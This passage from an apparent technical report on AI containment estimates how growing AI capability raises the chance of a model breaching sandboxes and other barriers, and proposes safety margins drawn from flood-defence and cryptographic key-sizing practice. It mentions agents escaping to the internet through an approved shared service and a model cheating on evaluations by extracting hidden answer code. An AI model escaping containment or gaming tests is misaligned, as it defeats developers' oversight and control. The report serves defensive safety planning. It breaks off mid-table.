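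### How fast horizons are growing

METR's estimate of the doubling time depends heavily on where the trend begins. Its January update (METR, 2026) put the doubling time of the 50 per cent horizon at 196.5 days for the full series since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023, and 88.6 days since 2024. The choice of tasks matters as well. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, revised some old ones and moved to new testing software, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably reflect a slightly different trend, though the software, random variation between runs and a somewhat different selection of models may also have contributed.

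Cybersecurity skill is closer to what an AI system needs to get past a sandbox. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Leaving out any single model gives a February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

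Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, worked with ten professional security experts to apply METR's method to offensive cybersecurity. It found that AI capability in this area has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Putting each of these estimates into the three-year example, with the same 1 per cent start and the same slope, gives:

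| Estimate | Horizon doubles every | Hazard rate doubles every | Chance of breach in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, cyber, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 17 months | 7% |
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 | 8 months | 14 months | 8% |
| METR, mainly software, since 2019 | 6.5 months | 11 months | 11% |
| Lyptus, cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 10 months | 13% |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 8 months | 19% |
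| METR, mainly software, since 2023 | 4.3 months | 7 months | 22% |
| METR, mainly software, since 2024 | 2.9 months | 5 months | 59% |

The estimates disagree less than they appear to in the table, because the slowest ones include years of slower progress before 2024. A developer sizing a barrier now has more reason to use the recent figures, which still range from 2.9 to 5.7 months, partly because of analysts' choices. Using METR's data, AISI estimated the doubling time of the 80 per cent horizon since late 2024 at 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The 4 months assumed in the three-year example is therefore reasonable, but it is not the worst case.

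Fortunately, g depends on how quickly horizons double, not on how long they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for errors in METR's figures for how long humans take. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would affect the starting rate λ₀, which depends on the actual horizon. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in November 2026 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

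Growth on tests may overstate growth in practice. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real research work is messier than METR's tasks. He points out that the 80 per cent horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. That is a fair objection to extrapolating horizons, but a barrier may be more like a test task than like open-ended research, since an attempt to get past it usually either works or doesn't.

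OpenAI's internal data allow a more direct check because they show success rates on tasks of fixed length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success doubled about every 4.6 months on the shorter tasks and every 3.8 months on the longer ones. Both are faster than the 7 months in the example, even though Naam considers these real-world data disappointing. A hazard rate that doubled every 4.6 months would bring the three-year chance of breach to about 70 per cent. However, these are OpenAI's own estimates for research work, and the success rates are far higher than the breach rates any developer would accept for a sandbox.

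g doesn't have to stay constant either. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how far AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

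The factor of 1.9 cannot go straight into the formula because it comes from an index score, not a time horizon. But if g in the example doubled after the first year, the chance of breach would be about 14 per cent after two years and 80 per cent after three.

### How steeply success falls with difficulty

The slope of 0.58 comes from one model on one set of tasks, and most of the known problems with it make it too low. METR discovered in early 2026 that a mistake in its fitting method had made all its curves slightly too shallow, and the Opus 4.5 figures predate the correction. Models also sometimes fail very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve further.

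METR compared alternative fits by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and a logistic curve with one slope for all models did best. METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 under that fit imply a slope of about 0.84. With this slope, the odds rise 1.8-fold each time the horizon doubles, and the three-year chance of breach is about 66 per cent instead of 25. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, the 50 and 80 per cent horizons of 59 and 15 minutes imply a slope of about 1.

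The curve may not have a single slope. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks hardly get harder for AI systems between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, the relation is close to a straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Any barrier worth building should take a skilled human more than half an hour to get through, so the logistic rule is probably least misleading where a developer would want to use it.

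A larger problem is that nobody knows the shape of the curve for tasks far beyond the horizon, and breaching a strong barrier has to be such a task. The most useful discussion of this is an exchange about why AI agents fail at long tasks.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. This might be because a long task consists of many steps, and failing any one of them ruins the attempt. The success rate then decays exponentially with task length, and the 50 per cent horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life has a 50 per cent chance of success at a one-hour task, 25 per cent at two hours and 12.5 per cent at three. Under this model, the 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet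 the ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He presented the model as suggestive and asked for a formal statistical comparison.

Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, which includes Ord's model as the special case where the shape parameter, κ (kappa), equals 1. κ was below 1 for every AI model, which means an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task. Humans had a κ of 0.37, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading AI models, which suggests that humans recover better from their mistakes. More capable models had lower failure rates overall, but κ did not clearly improve with capability.

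In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord says he was convinced of this because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would prove little, he says, because the formula has an extra parameter. The results for Opus 4.5 alone also support a declining hazard rate. If the rate were constant, the model's half-life of 289 minutes would imply an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 minutes that METR reported.

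Ord and Hamilton's hazard rate counts the agent's failures per minute of human task time within one attempt, whereas λ(t) counts the barrier's failures per year, over a period in which new models may arrive. A hazard rate that falls during a task does not make breaches rarer from month to month. If anything, it makes containment harder, because an agent that has already got partway past a barrier becomes less likely to fail at the rest. Capability growth links the two rates. Ord notes that if the agent's failure rate halves every seven months, its horizon doubles over the same period.

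The exchange matters for sizing a barrier because the curves imply different speeds of growth. Suppose a barrier currently stops Opus 4.5 in 99 of 100 attempts. The table compares the logistic curve, a Weibull curve through the same two horizons (κ ≈ 0.48), and Ord's original model with the same half-life.

| Curve | Time a skilled human would need to get past the barrier | Success per attempt after one horizon doubling | After two | After three |
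|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12,500 hours | 1.5% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Weibull | 250 hours | 3.7% | 9.3% | 18% |
| Constant failure rate | 32 hours | 10% | 32% | 56% |

The curves differ more for stronger barriers. If the chance of breach per attempt starts at 0.01 per cent, one doubling of the horizon multiplies it by 1.5 on the logistic curve, by about 13 on the Weibull curve and by 100 with a constant failure rate.

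METR's data cannot settle which curve is right, because none of its tasks takes a human more than 30 hours. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted better for seven AI models and the Weibull curve for another seven. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible, but both writers stress that the extremes are unknown. For example, the Weibull curve puts the 99 per cent horizon at a twentieth of the logistic estimate. Both writers were mostly concerned with such very reliable performance on short tasks, but rare success on very long tasks is just as uncertain.

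There is some reason to doubt the logistic curve. It implies that a barrier has to take a skilled human about six working years to get through before Opus 4.5 fails at it 99 times out of 100, which seems implausible. It also gives the slowest growth of the curves in the table, so a developer who uses the 7-month doubling time should treat that figure as optimistic.

### More attempts

The hazard rate also rises if the system makes more attempts, and this growth compounds with the growth in capability. In the three-year example, if the number of attempts also doubled every year, the hazard rate would double about every 4.4 months, and the chance of a breach within three years would be about 78 per cent.

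Even if capability doesn't grow, repeated attempts can turn a tiny chance of breach into a substantial one. If each attempt has a 0.01 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,200 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^1200, or about 11 per cent. The figure of 1,200 is realistic because about that many agents used the message board in the Hugging Face incident.

Attempts by copies of one model at the same barrier are correlated, so they can't be treated as independent. GPT-5 has a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varies widely between tasks of roughly that length. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts do not help with the tasks it always fails.

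Suppose one sandbox in 1,000 has a flaw that the model can exploit in a tenth of its attempts, and the other 999 have no flaw it can exploit. The average chance per attempt is still 0.01 per cent. But the chance that 1,200 attempts at a randomly chosen sandbox produce a breach is only 0.1 per cent, and almost all of that risk arises in the first 50 attempts. METR also tried a fit in which all attempts at a task share a success probability that varies around the curve. With the amount of variation METR assumed, 1,200 attempts would produce a breach about 0.4 per cent of the time. METR chose that amount for its own tasks, so the figure only indicates how much dependence between attempts could matter.

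This dependence is less reassuring when the system changes. If a new checkpoint can exploit a flaw, so can every copy of it. Breaches would tend to come soon after an upgrade, and in several places at once if the developer uses the same sandbox design throughout.

When agents share what they learn, as the Hugging Face agents did, their attempts depend on each other in a different way. Each failure can make the next attempt more likely to succeed, which could push the chance of a breach above 11 per cent.

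Sharing also complicates the idea of a barrier's difficulty. METR does not count a job as one long task if people could easily split it into independent pieces, as they could when searching a huge text for a few hidden items. Looking for a flaw in a large piece of software can be such a job. If 1,000 agents each examine a different part, a search that would take one skilled human 1,000 hours becomes 1,000 one-hour tasks. A developer who entered d = 1,000 hours would badly overestimate the barrier's difficulty.

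### Capability and control on one scale

So far the barrier has stayed the same while the system improved. A developer can also strengthen the barrier, and if d doubles whenever h doubles, the chance of success per attempt does not change. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express this kind of comparison in general form as a capability–control gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

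C_AI(t) stands for those capabilities of AI systems at time t that could have serious consequences. C_control(t) stands for the combined ability of developers, institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what the systems do. The gap between the two widens whenever C_AI rises faster than C_control.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the subtraction makes sense only if both quantities use the same scale, which these two do not. Rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable. They add that a widening gap can still leave an adequate margin, that a constant gap may already be unsafe, and that neither the gap nor its rate of change is the probability of a catastrophe. Their G(t) is shorthand for a question that an assessor has to answer another way.

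For a single barrier, the logistic rule offers a possible scale because it measures both the system and the barrier in skilled-human time. If C_AI is the logarithm of h and C_control is the logarithm of d, then the log odds of success are β times the gap, C_AI − C_control. The gap then corresponds only to the probability that one attempt gets past one barrier. The accuracy of that probability depends on an estimate of d and on a curve that no one has checked for tasks this long.

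Averaging these gaps over all the barriers would be a mistake. Sienicki and Sienicki prefer separate requirements for each way that control can fail, because improvements in some places can raise a combined score while protection elsewhere remains inadequate. In the Hugging Face incident, agents reached the internet through a shared internal service. A stronger sandbox around each agent would have improved the combined score without closing that route.

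## Sizing a barrier with room for growth

To allow for growth, developers have to size a barrier for the hazard they expect at the end of its service life. Flood engineers have worked out how to do this for dikes in a changing climate, and cryptographers do it for secret keys that must outlast several generations of computers.

### Flood defence

Engineers traditionally design a dike for a return level, the water level that floods exceed on average once in a stated number of years. If the climate stays the same, the chance that a flood exceeds the T-year level is 1/T each year, and the chance of at least one such flood in N years is 1 − (1 − 1/T)^N.

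In a changing climate, each year t has its own probability p_t. The dike gets through the period only if it gets through every year, so if the years are independent,

risk over the design life = 1 − ∏(1 − p_t)

The symbol ∏ means the terms for all the years are multiplied. When the yearly probabilities are small, their sum is close to the cumulative hazard H(T), and the formula gives almost the same answer as 1 − exp(−H(T)).

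Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, turn this formula into a design rule. The engineer chooses a service period and an acceptable risk of flooding over the whole period. The design life level is the water level that floods have that probability of exceeding during the period. In their invented example, the typical yearly maximum and its spread both grow by 0.2 per cent a year. A dike in service from 2015 to 2064 with an accepted risk of 5 per cent must be 11.5 metres high, compared with 10.9 metres if the climate stayed as it was in 2015. By the same formulas, a 10.9-metre dike in the changing climate would face a risk of about 6.5 per cent in those 50 years and about 10 per cent in the next 50.

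A variant, the minimax design life level, limits the risk in each year. With a limit of 0.1 per cent, the dike has to be 12.0 metres high to meet it in 2064, the riskiest year. An overall risk of 5 per cent also averages about 0.1 per cent a year, so the extra half metre is needed to keep the later years from being riskier than the average.

The choice between the two rules matters more for AI containment, where the hazard can grow much faster. In the earlier three-year example, a hazard rate that started at 1 per cent a year and doubled every 7 months gave a 25 per cent chance of breach. A developer who accepts a 3 per cent risk over the three years would need a starting rate of about 0.1 per cent a year. To keep the rate from exceeding 1 per cent a year during that time, the developer would need to start at about 0.03 per cent.

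Rootzén and Katz also explain why two simpler measures are unsuitable. The first is the level that floods will exceed once, on average, during the period. A dike built to that level has a cumulative hazard of 1, which means a 63 per cent chance of at least one flood. The second is the expected waiting time until the first flood. For the 11.5-metre dike, this is 251 years if the trend continues forever and 788 years if it stops in 2064, so it depends mostly on what happens after the dike has left service. A sandbox's mean time to breach likewise depends mostly on what happens after the sandbox is retired.

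For flood design, Read and Vogel (2016), in *Hazard function theory for nonstationary natural hazards*, set the hazard rate at each moment equal to the current probability that an event exceeds the design load, so the usual formulas for cumulative hazard and survival apply. A structure built for the 500-year event has a 90 per cent chance of lasting 50 years if nothing changes. If the size of events grows by 10 per cent every decade and the hazard has moderate variability, that chance falls to about 10 per cent by their formula. The cumulative hazard then reaches 1 after about 36 years instead of 500.

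In this example, events become about 60 per cent larger over the 50 years, but the hazard rate becomes almost 60 times as high. Very few events exceed the design load at first, so a modest increase in size pushes many more over it. Read and Vogel found that this effect is stronger when events vary less in size. Copies of one AI model are probably much more alike than floods are, so the effect would be stronger for them. Read and Vogel assume that the trend continues for the whole period, which they acknowledge may be a worst case.

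Neither method removes the uncertainty about the trend. Rootzén and Katz used 75 years of rainfall records from Manjimup in Western Australia to estimate a design life level of 121 millimetres, with a standard error of 36. They add that trends that fit past data almost equally well can diverge later. They advise accepting less risk when the model is very uncertain, planning at the design stage for later strengthening, and re-evaluating the risk regularly. This advice applies even more to AI developers, who have far shorter records and face much faster growth.

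### Cryptographic keys

Cryptography is a closer comparison than the weather because attackers' computing power has grown exponentially for decades. A key is a secret string of bits. An attacker who knows no better method can try every possible key, called exhaustive search. A key of b bits has 2^b possible values, so each additional bit doubles the work.

Lenstra and Verheul (2001), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, give a rule for choosing the length. Their reference point is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a widely used cipher with a 56-bit key, which they assume was adequate for commercial use in 1982. They also assume that the computing power an attacker can buy for a dollar doubles every 18 months, which calls for 12/18 of a bit a year, and that attackers' budgets double every ten years, which calls for another tenth. For a cipher as fast as DES, a key that must hold until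 year y therefore needs

56 + (y − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10) bits

The required key length grows by about 0.77 bits a year. The formula gives 77.5 bits for 2010, which rounds up to 78, and 92.8 bits for 2030, which rounds up to 93. The user enters the last year in which the data must stay secret, so the formula sizes the key for the end of the period.

Lenstra and Verheul compared their assumptions with real designs for machines that search for DES keys. They extrapolated from a 1980 design and predicted that a million-dollar machine would need about 6 hours in 1993. A detailed design from that year needed 3.5 hours. They predicted 4.6 hours for a $130,000 machine in 1998, but the one engineers built took 112 hours, apparently because small projects are less cost-effective. This prediction was off by a factor of 24, which corresponds to fewer than five bits of key length. Cryptographers can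 usually add a few extra bits, so they can tolerate errors of this size.

For public-key systems such as RSA, attackers have better methods than exhaustive search, and these methods keep improving. Lenstra and Verheul assume that the improvements halve the work every 18 months. Together with growing computing power and budgets, this means that a fixed RSA key becomes half as hard for attackers to break about every 8 months. AI containment resembles this case more than exhaustive search, because much of an AI system's growth is in skill.

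A containment designer can borrow the structure of the rule: a reference point, a rate of growth and an end date. The numbers are much harder to transfer, because the length of a key determines the effort of exhaustive search, while no such law links the design of a sandbox to the effort of escaping it. Sandboxes also have no equivalent of the extra bit, a small change that reliably doubles the effort, because adding another check can leave the easiest way out as easy as before.

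Even in cryptography, the rule covers only part of the problem. In Lenstra and Verheul's experience, nearly all failures come from badly designed protocols or weak passwords rather than short keys. They describe networks that accept 14-character passwords, which should be strong enough, but encrypt each one as two separate halves, so an attacker only has to break 7 characters at a time. Most of a sandbox's components can fail in this way.

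A single new idea can break a whole family of ciphers, as happened to the knapsack systems of the 1980s, and no extra key length would have helped. In containment, the contained system itself could be the attacker that finds such an idea.

### A margin for AI containment

Developers can set out the evidence for containment in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) ask for an acceptably low probability of catastrophe during a deployment window, for example below 0.1 per cent. Like the design life level, this target specifies a period and a risk. If the developer wants to extend the window, regulators have to reassess the case.

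Containment falls under what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, the claim that a system cannot cause a catastrophe given the measures around it. This claim has to remain true even if the system learns or the developer modifies the system during the window. Clymer and colleagues say the developer can deal with improvements in the software around a model by arguing that they will be too small to make the system dangerous, or by monitoring progress and re-assessing when necessary.

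The first argument amounts to claiming a safety margin, strength beyond what the latest assessment calls for. But the second needs a margin as well, because capability continues to grow between the test and the moment a stronger barrier is ready. Three periods add up:

- the measurement delay m, from testing the system to having usable results
- the re-assessment interval r, from one decision about the barrier to the next
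- the lead time l, from deciding to strengthen the barrier to having the stronger one in service

If capability doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^((m + r + l)/D) over the three periods. The test may also have shown less than the system could do with better tools, prompting or effort. This difference is the elicitation gap, which we can express as a factor E. Then

margin = E × 2^((m + r + l)/D)

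Suppose a developer tests a system on 1 January, receives the results on 1 February and sizes the barrier from them. At the next decision, on 1 August, new results show that the barrier needs strengthening, and the stronger barrier enters service on the following 1 January. The original barrier must therefore hold for 12 months after the test used to size it: 1 month until the results arrive, 6 until the next decision and 5 until the stronger barrier is in service. With a doubling time of 4 months, it needs a margin of 2³ = 8. If the system could actually do tasks twice as long as the test showed, the margin must be 16.

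The replacement barrier needs the same margin. Its designers base it on a test run on 1 July, so their information is six months old when the barrier enters service, and the barrier then has to last another six months.

The margin multiplies the barrier's difficulty, measured in skilled-human time. If today's test results call for a 500-hour barrier, the developer should build an 8,000-hour one, a factor of 16. This factor is the same for the logistic curve, the Weibull curve and the constant failure rate, because all three depend only on the ratio of the barrier's difficulty to the system's time horizon.

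On the logistic curve from the three-year example, a barrier with the eightfold growth margin would start with a hazard rate of 0.3 per cent a year and reach 1 per cent after 12 months. The chance of breach in that year would be about 0.6 per cent. Without the margin, the rate would start at 1 per cent and the chance would be 1.9 per cent. On the steeper curves, leaving out the margin would increase the chance of breach by much more.

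The margin is sensitive to the schedule and the doubling time. These figures all include a twofold elicitation gap, and the doubling times cover the range of recent estimates:

| Delay, interval and lead time (months) | Doubling every 2.9 months | Every 4 months | Every 5.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 6 + 5 | 35 | 16 | 8.6 |
| 1 + 3 + 5 | 17 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 1 + 1 + 5 | 11 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| 1 + 1 + 1 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

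Cutting a month from any part of the schedule reduces the required margin by the same proportion, about 16 per cent if capability doubles every 4 months. Testing more often has limited value if strengthening a barrier takes five months, because the margin must still cover growth during those months. At the same growth rate, a barrier that must go three years without replacement would need a margin of a factor of 512 for growth alone.

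The formula leaves out several things, including sudden jumps in capability. Epoch AI estimated that the April version of Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. A jump of that size would use up about seven of the twelve months at once.

It also ignores growth in the number of attempts. If attempts double, the chance of success per attempt has to halve to keep the hazard rate the same. A barrier that currently stops 99 attempts in 100 would then have to be about 3.4 times as difficult on the logistic curve, 1.3 times on the Weibull curve and 1.15 times with a constant failure rate. The margin for attempts therefore depends on which curve is right, unlike the margin for capability.

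Most importantly, the margin multiplies a starting value that nobody can yet estimate well. Someone still has to decide that today's system needs a 500-hour barrier and then establish that a particular sandbox provides 8,000 hours. Some flood engineers have proposed a similar shortcut, adding a safety factor to a design that assumes a constant climate. Rootzén and Katz prefer to calculate the risk directly, and they are probably right where decades of records exist. Without such records, an explicit factor is better than sizing the barrier only for the system's capability on the day of the test, and it helps the developer see which delays are worth shortening.

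### Growth and layered barriers

Adding more layers may be an easier way to get a large margin, but that margin can shrink quickly as capability grows. If three layers each fail against 1 per cent of serious attempts, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million attempts. If growing capability triples each layer's failure rate to 3 per cent, the joint rate rises 27-fold, to 27 in a million, although a check of any single layer would show only a threefold rise.

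If the failure rate of each of k independent layers grows by a factor of f, the joint failure rate grows by a factor of f^k. If three independent layers each weakened as fast as the barrier in the three-year example, their joint failure rate would double every 2.3 months and rise 27-fold in about 11 months.

Layers are still very useful. All three fail together 27 times in a million, while a single layer that fails 3 per cent of the time fails about 1,100 times as often. Before the growth, a single layer failed 10,000 times as often as all three together, so the developer has lost most of that advantage even though every layer is still in place. A fourth independent layer, also failing 3 per cent of the time, would bring the joint failure rate back to just under one in a million.

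The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose one serious attempt in 1,000 uses a skill that defeats all three layers. The joint failure rate is then about 1,000 in a million, a thousand times the rate calculated by multiplying the layers' separate failure rates. If growth triples the share of such attempts, the joint rate only triples, but it reaches 3,000 in a million. A slowly rising joint rate may therefore indicate that the layers share a weakness.

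Growth can also create a shared weakness that did not exist at the first assessment. An early system might need unrelated tricks to get past a sandbox and a monitor, while a later one could get past both with a general ability to find software flaws. Developers should therefore re-assess the layers together as well as one at a time. They can also choose layers that fail for different reasons, ideally including one whose strength doesn't depend on the system's skill. If one of the three layers kept its 1 per cent failure rate while the rates of the other two tripled, the joint rate would rise 9-fold instead of 27-fold.

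### Barriers that remove a channel

How well a sandbox, a virtual machine or a monitor contains a system depends on that system's skill, because each leaves some way out and works only as long as the system can't use it.

Other barriers remove the route. If a computer has no network cable and no wireless hardware, better hacking skills will not get the system online. A developer can also leave a password out of the test environment instead of hiding it, or withhold a tool instead of telling the system not to use it. These barriers can still fail, for example if someone plugs in a cable, but they do not automatically become more likely to fail with each new checkpoint, so they need little or no growth margin for the channel they remove.

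The hard part is making sure the channel is really gone. A firewall that permits only a few approved connections may look like disconnection on a diagram, but whether it holds still depends on the system's skill, because the system may be able to misuse an approved connection. The Hugging Face agents got out through an approved service, and in Irregular's test the supposedly missing connection was open all along.

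Disconnection also leaves other channels open. People have to carry data in and results out, and either could contain something harmful. Software the system writes can reach a connected machine without any break-in if someone later runs it there. The people who read the system's answers are another channel, and their job gets harder as the system becomes more persuasive or better at hiding flaws in its code. Human review is therefore a skill-dependent barrier and needs its own margin, which is probably even harder to estimate than the margin for a sandbox.

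Closing every channel would remove these risks, but also most of the system's usefulness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that even minimal communication with a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than the best human minds, could not be guaranteed safe. Yet a developer who wants useful work from a system has to keep at least one channel open. Many tests, however, need less access than developers give them. If a test requires only a known set of software tools, for instance, staff can install the tools beforehand and disconnect the network.

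### The claim that containment is impossible

If no barrier could hold a sufficiently capable system, no margin would be large enough. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that this is the case in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016 preprint, journal version 2021), using a proof from computability theory, the study of what computer programs can work out.

Their proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually finish or run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues then reason as follows:

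1. Suppose a perfect checker exists that can determine, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I and afterwards runs a routine that harms people.
3. The new program causes harm only if T finishes, because otherwise it never gets to the harmful routine.
4. By checking the new program for harm, the perfect checker would therefore also determine whether T finishes. No program can do this in every case, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

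"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" defines a superintelligence as containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need a checker that always predicts harm correctly. The paper argues that no such checker can exist and concludes that containment is impossible.

The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the paper's title implies. It rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. A checker could still be right about many programs and refuse to run the rest. This would not meet the paper's definition of containment, which requires allowing everything harmless, but a developer may gladly accept some unnecessary refusals.

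The proof also depends on programs that can run for an unlimited time. Anyone can find out whether a program finishes within a day by running it for a day. Predicting what a capable AI system would do to the outside world in that day is still extremely difficult, and Alfonseca and colleagues reasonably call the necessary simulation infeasible in practice. But the theorem does not measure how large this practical difficulty is.

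The argument has very little to do with intelligence. The harmful program in step 2 need not be intelligent, and the same reasoning rules out a perfect checker for phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety. The theorem applies equally to the weakest early language models and to a superintelligence, so a developer cannot use it to work out how quickly a barrier becomes inadequate or how large a margin to add.

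Most of the barriers in this report also work without predicting harm. Unplugging a cable blocks harmful and harmless connections alike. The proof itself relies on such a barrier, since it assumes that isolation from the outside world keeps T from hurting anyone while it runs. Alfonseca and colleagues do not dispute that complete isolation is possible, but they object that it would sacrifice the system's benefits. That is a good argument about what isolation gives up, but it does not show that containment is impossible.

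They also discuss formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as specified. They note that it works only for restricted programs and inputs, such as train scheduling software, and conclude that it cannot help with a superintelligence that takes in the state of the whole world. That may well be true of the AI system, but a developer could take the more practical approach of trying to verify the sandbox, which is a much smaller and more restricted program. The proof would cover only the software and hardware behaviour included in its model, but within those limits it would still hold as the AI system became more capable.

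## Why measured capability lags behind actual capability

Most barriers are too complicated to verify by proof, so developers have to compare a barrier's strength with the capability of the system inside. They estimate that capability from tests, and any error in the estimate carries over to how strong they make the barrier. Most known errors make a system look weaker than it is, although some make it look stronger.

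### What a failed test shows

An AI system that completes a task in a test can do that task, but one that fails may also be capable of it and have lacked good tools, helpful instructions or enough time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore concludes that tests can establish a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound.

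OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Project Naptime then ran the same model with a new scaffold, and it exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

The rise from 5 to 71 per cent multiplies the odds of success by about 47. Under the logistic rule with a slope of 1, the time horizon would have to become 47 times as long to produce the same rise. This conversion is rough because the rule comes from other tasks, and Barnett and Thiergart presumably picked a striking case. Even so, the elicitation gap of 2 in the earlier margin example looks small by comparison. Barnett and Thiergart think future models may depend less on scaffolds, which would narrow the gap, but they consider this very uncertain.

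A system may also learn while it works. One that narrowly fails at each part of a break-in could pick up the missing skills partway through a long session. Testing is also harder for containment than for human misuse. To assess misuse, testers only have to be better than human attackers at getting a capability out of the model, but a system acting on its own might use skills that no human has managed to elicit.

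Evaluators can still judge some systems too weak to defeat a barrier, even though tests can underestimate capability. A model that fails beginners' exercises even with good tools is very unlikely to get through a barrier that would take an expert months. In a safety case, this is called an inability argument. It doesn't require a proven upper bound on capability, only that the test result fall short of the threshold by more than any plausible elicitation gap.

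METR (2026) reasoned similarly in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It could not measure the model's time horizon reliably, but still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Those scores suggested that the model was not far beyond existing ones.

How long an inability argument stays valid depends on the assumed elicitation gap. Suppose a barrier becomes inadequate once the system's actual horizon is 64 times the horizon measured in testing. With a gap of 2, the horizon has to double five more times, which takes 20 months at one doubling every four months. With a gap of 47, it takes less than two months. Anyone making an inability argument should therefore state the largest gap it allows for and the date it expires.

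### When tests run out of hard tasks

A test cannot distinguish between two systems that both complete nearly all of its tasks. METR doubled the number of long tasks in its January 2026 set, but only 31 of the set's 228 tasks took a human eight hours or more. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measured time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

Near that limit, a few tasks can change the result substantially. When METR excluded publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because the model had done well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them. METR's confidence intervals, which account for the choice of tasks, often span a factor of 2 in each direction.

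Other errors near the limit make horizons too long. METR's estimates of human task times are noisy, so the longest ones are probably too high. Correcting for this might cut the leading models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, although METR cannot rule out any reduction from 0 to 60 per cent. Reasonable alternatives to its fitted curve lower these horizons by up to 35 per cent. The people whose times METR uses also know less about each task than someone who does that work every day.

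The type of task matters even more. In a post on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of tasks writing code for running models. Naam's objection that real research is messier than test tasks also applies here. A horizon measured on software tasks may therefore overstate or understate a system's ability to get past a particular barrier, depending on the tasks involved.

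The result can also depend on how evaluators score cheating. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It calculated the model's 50 per cent horizon in three ways.

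The table shows what each value would mean for a barrier that stops 99 of 100 attempts if the lowest value is right. The slopes come from Claude Opus 4.5 and may not fit GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon (95 per cent interval) | Success per attempt, logistic curve | Success per attempt, Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 1% | 1% |
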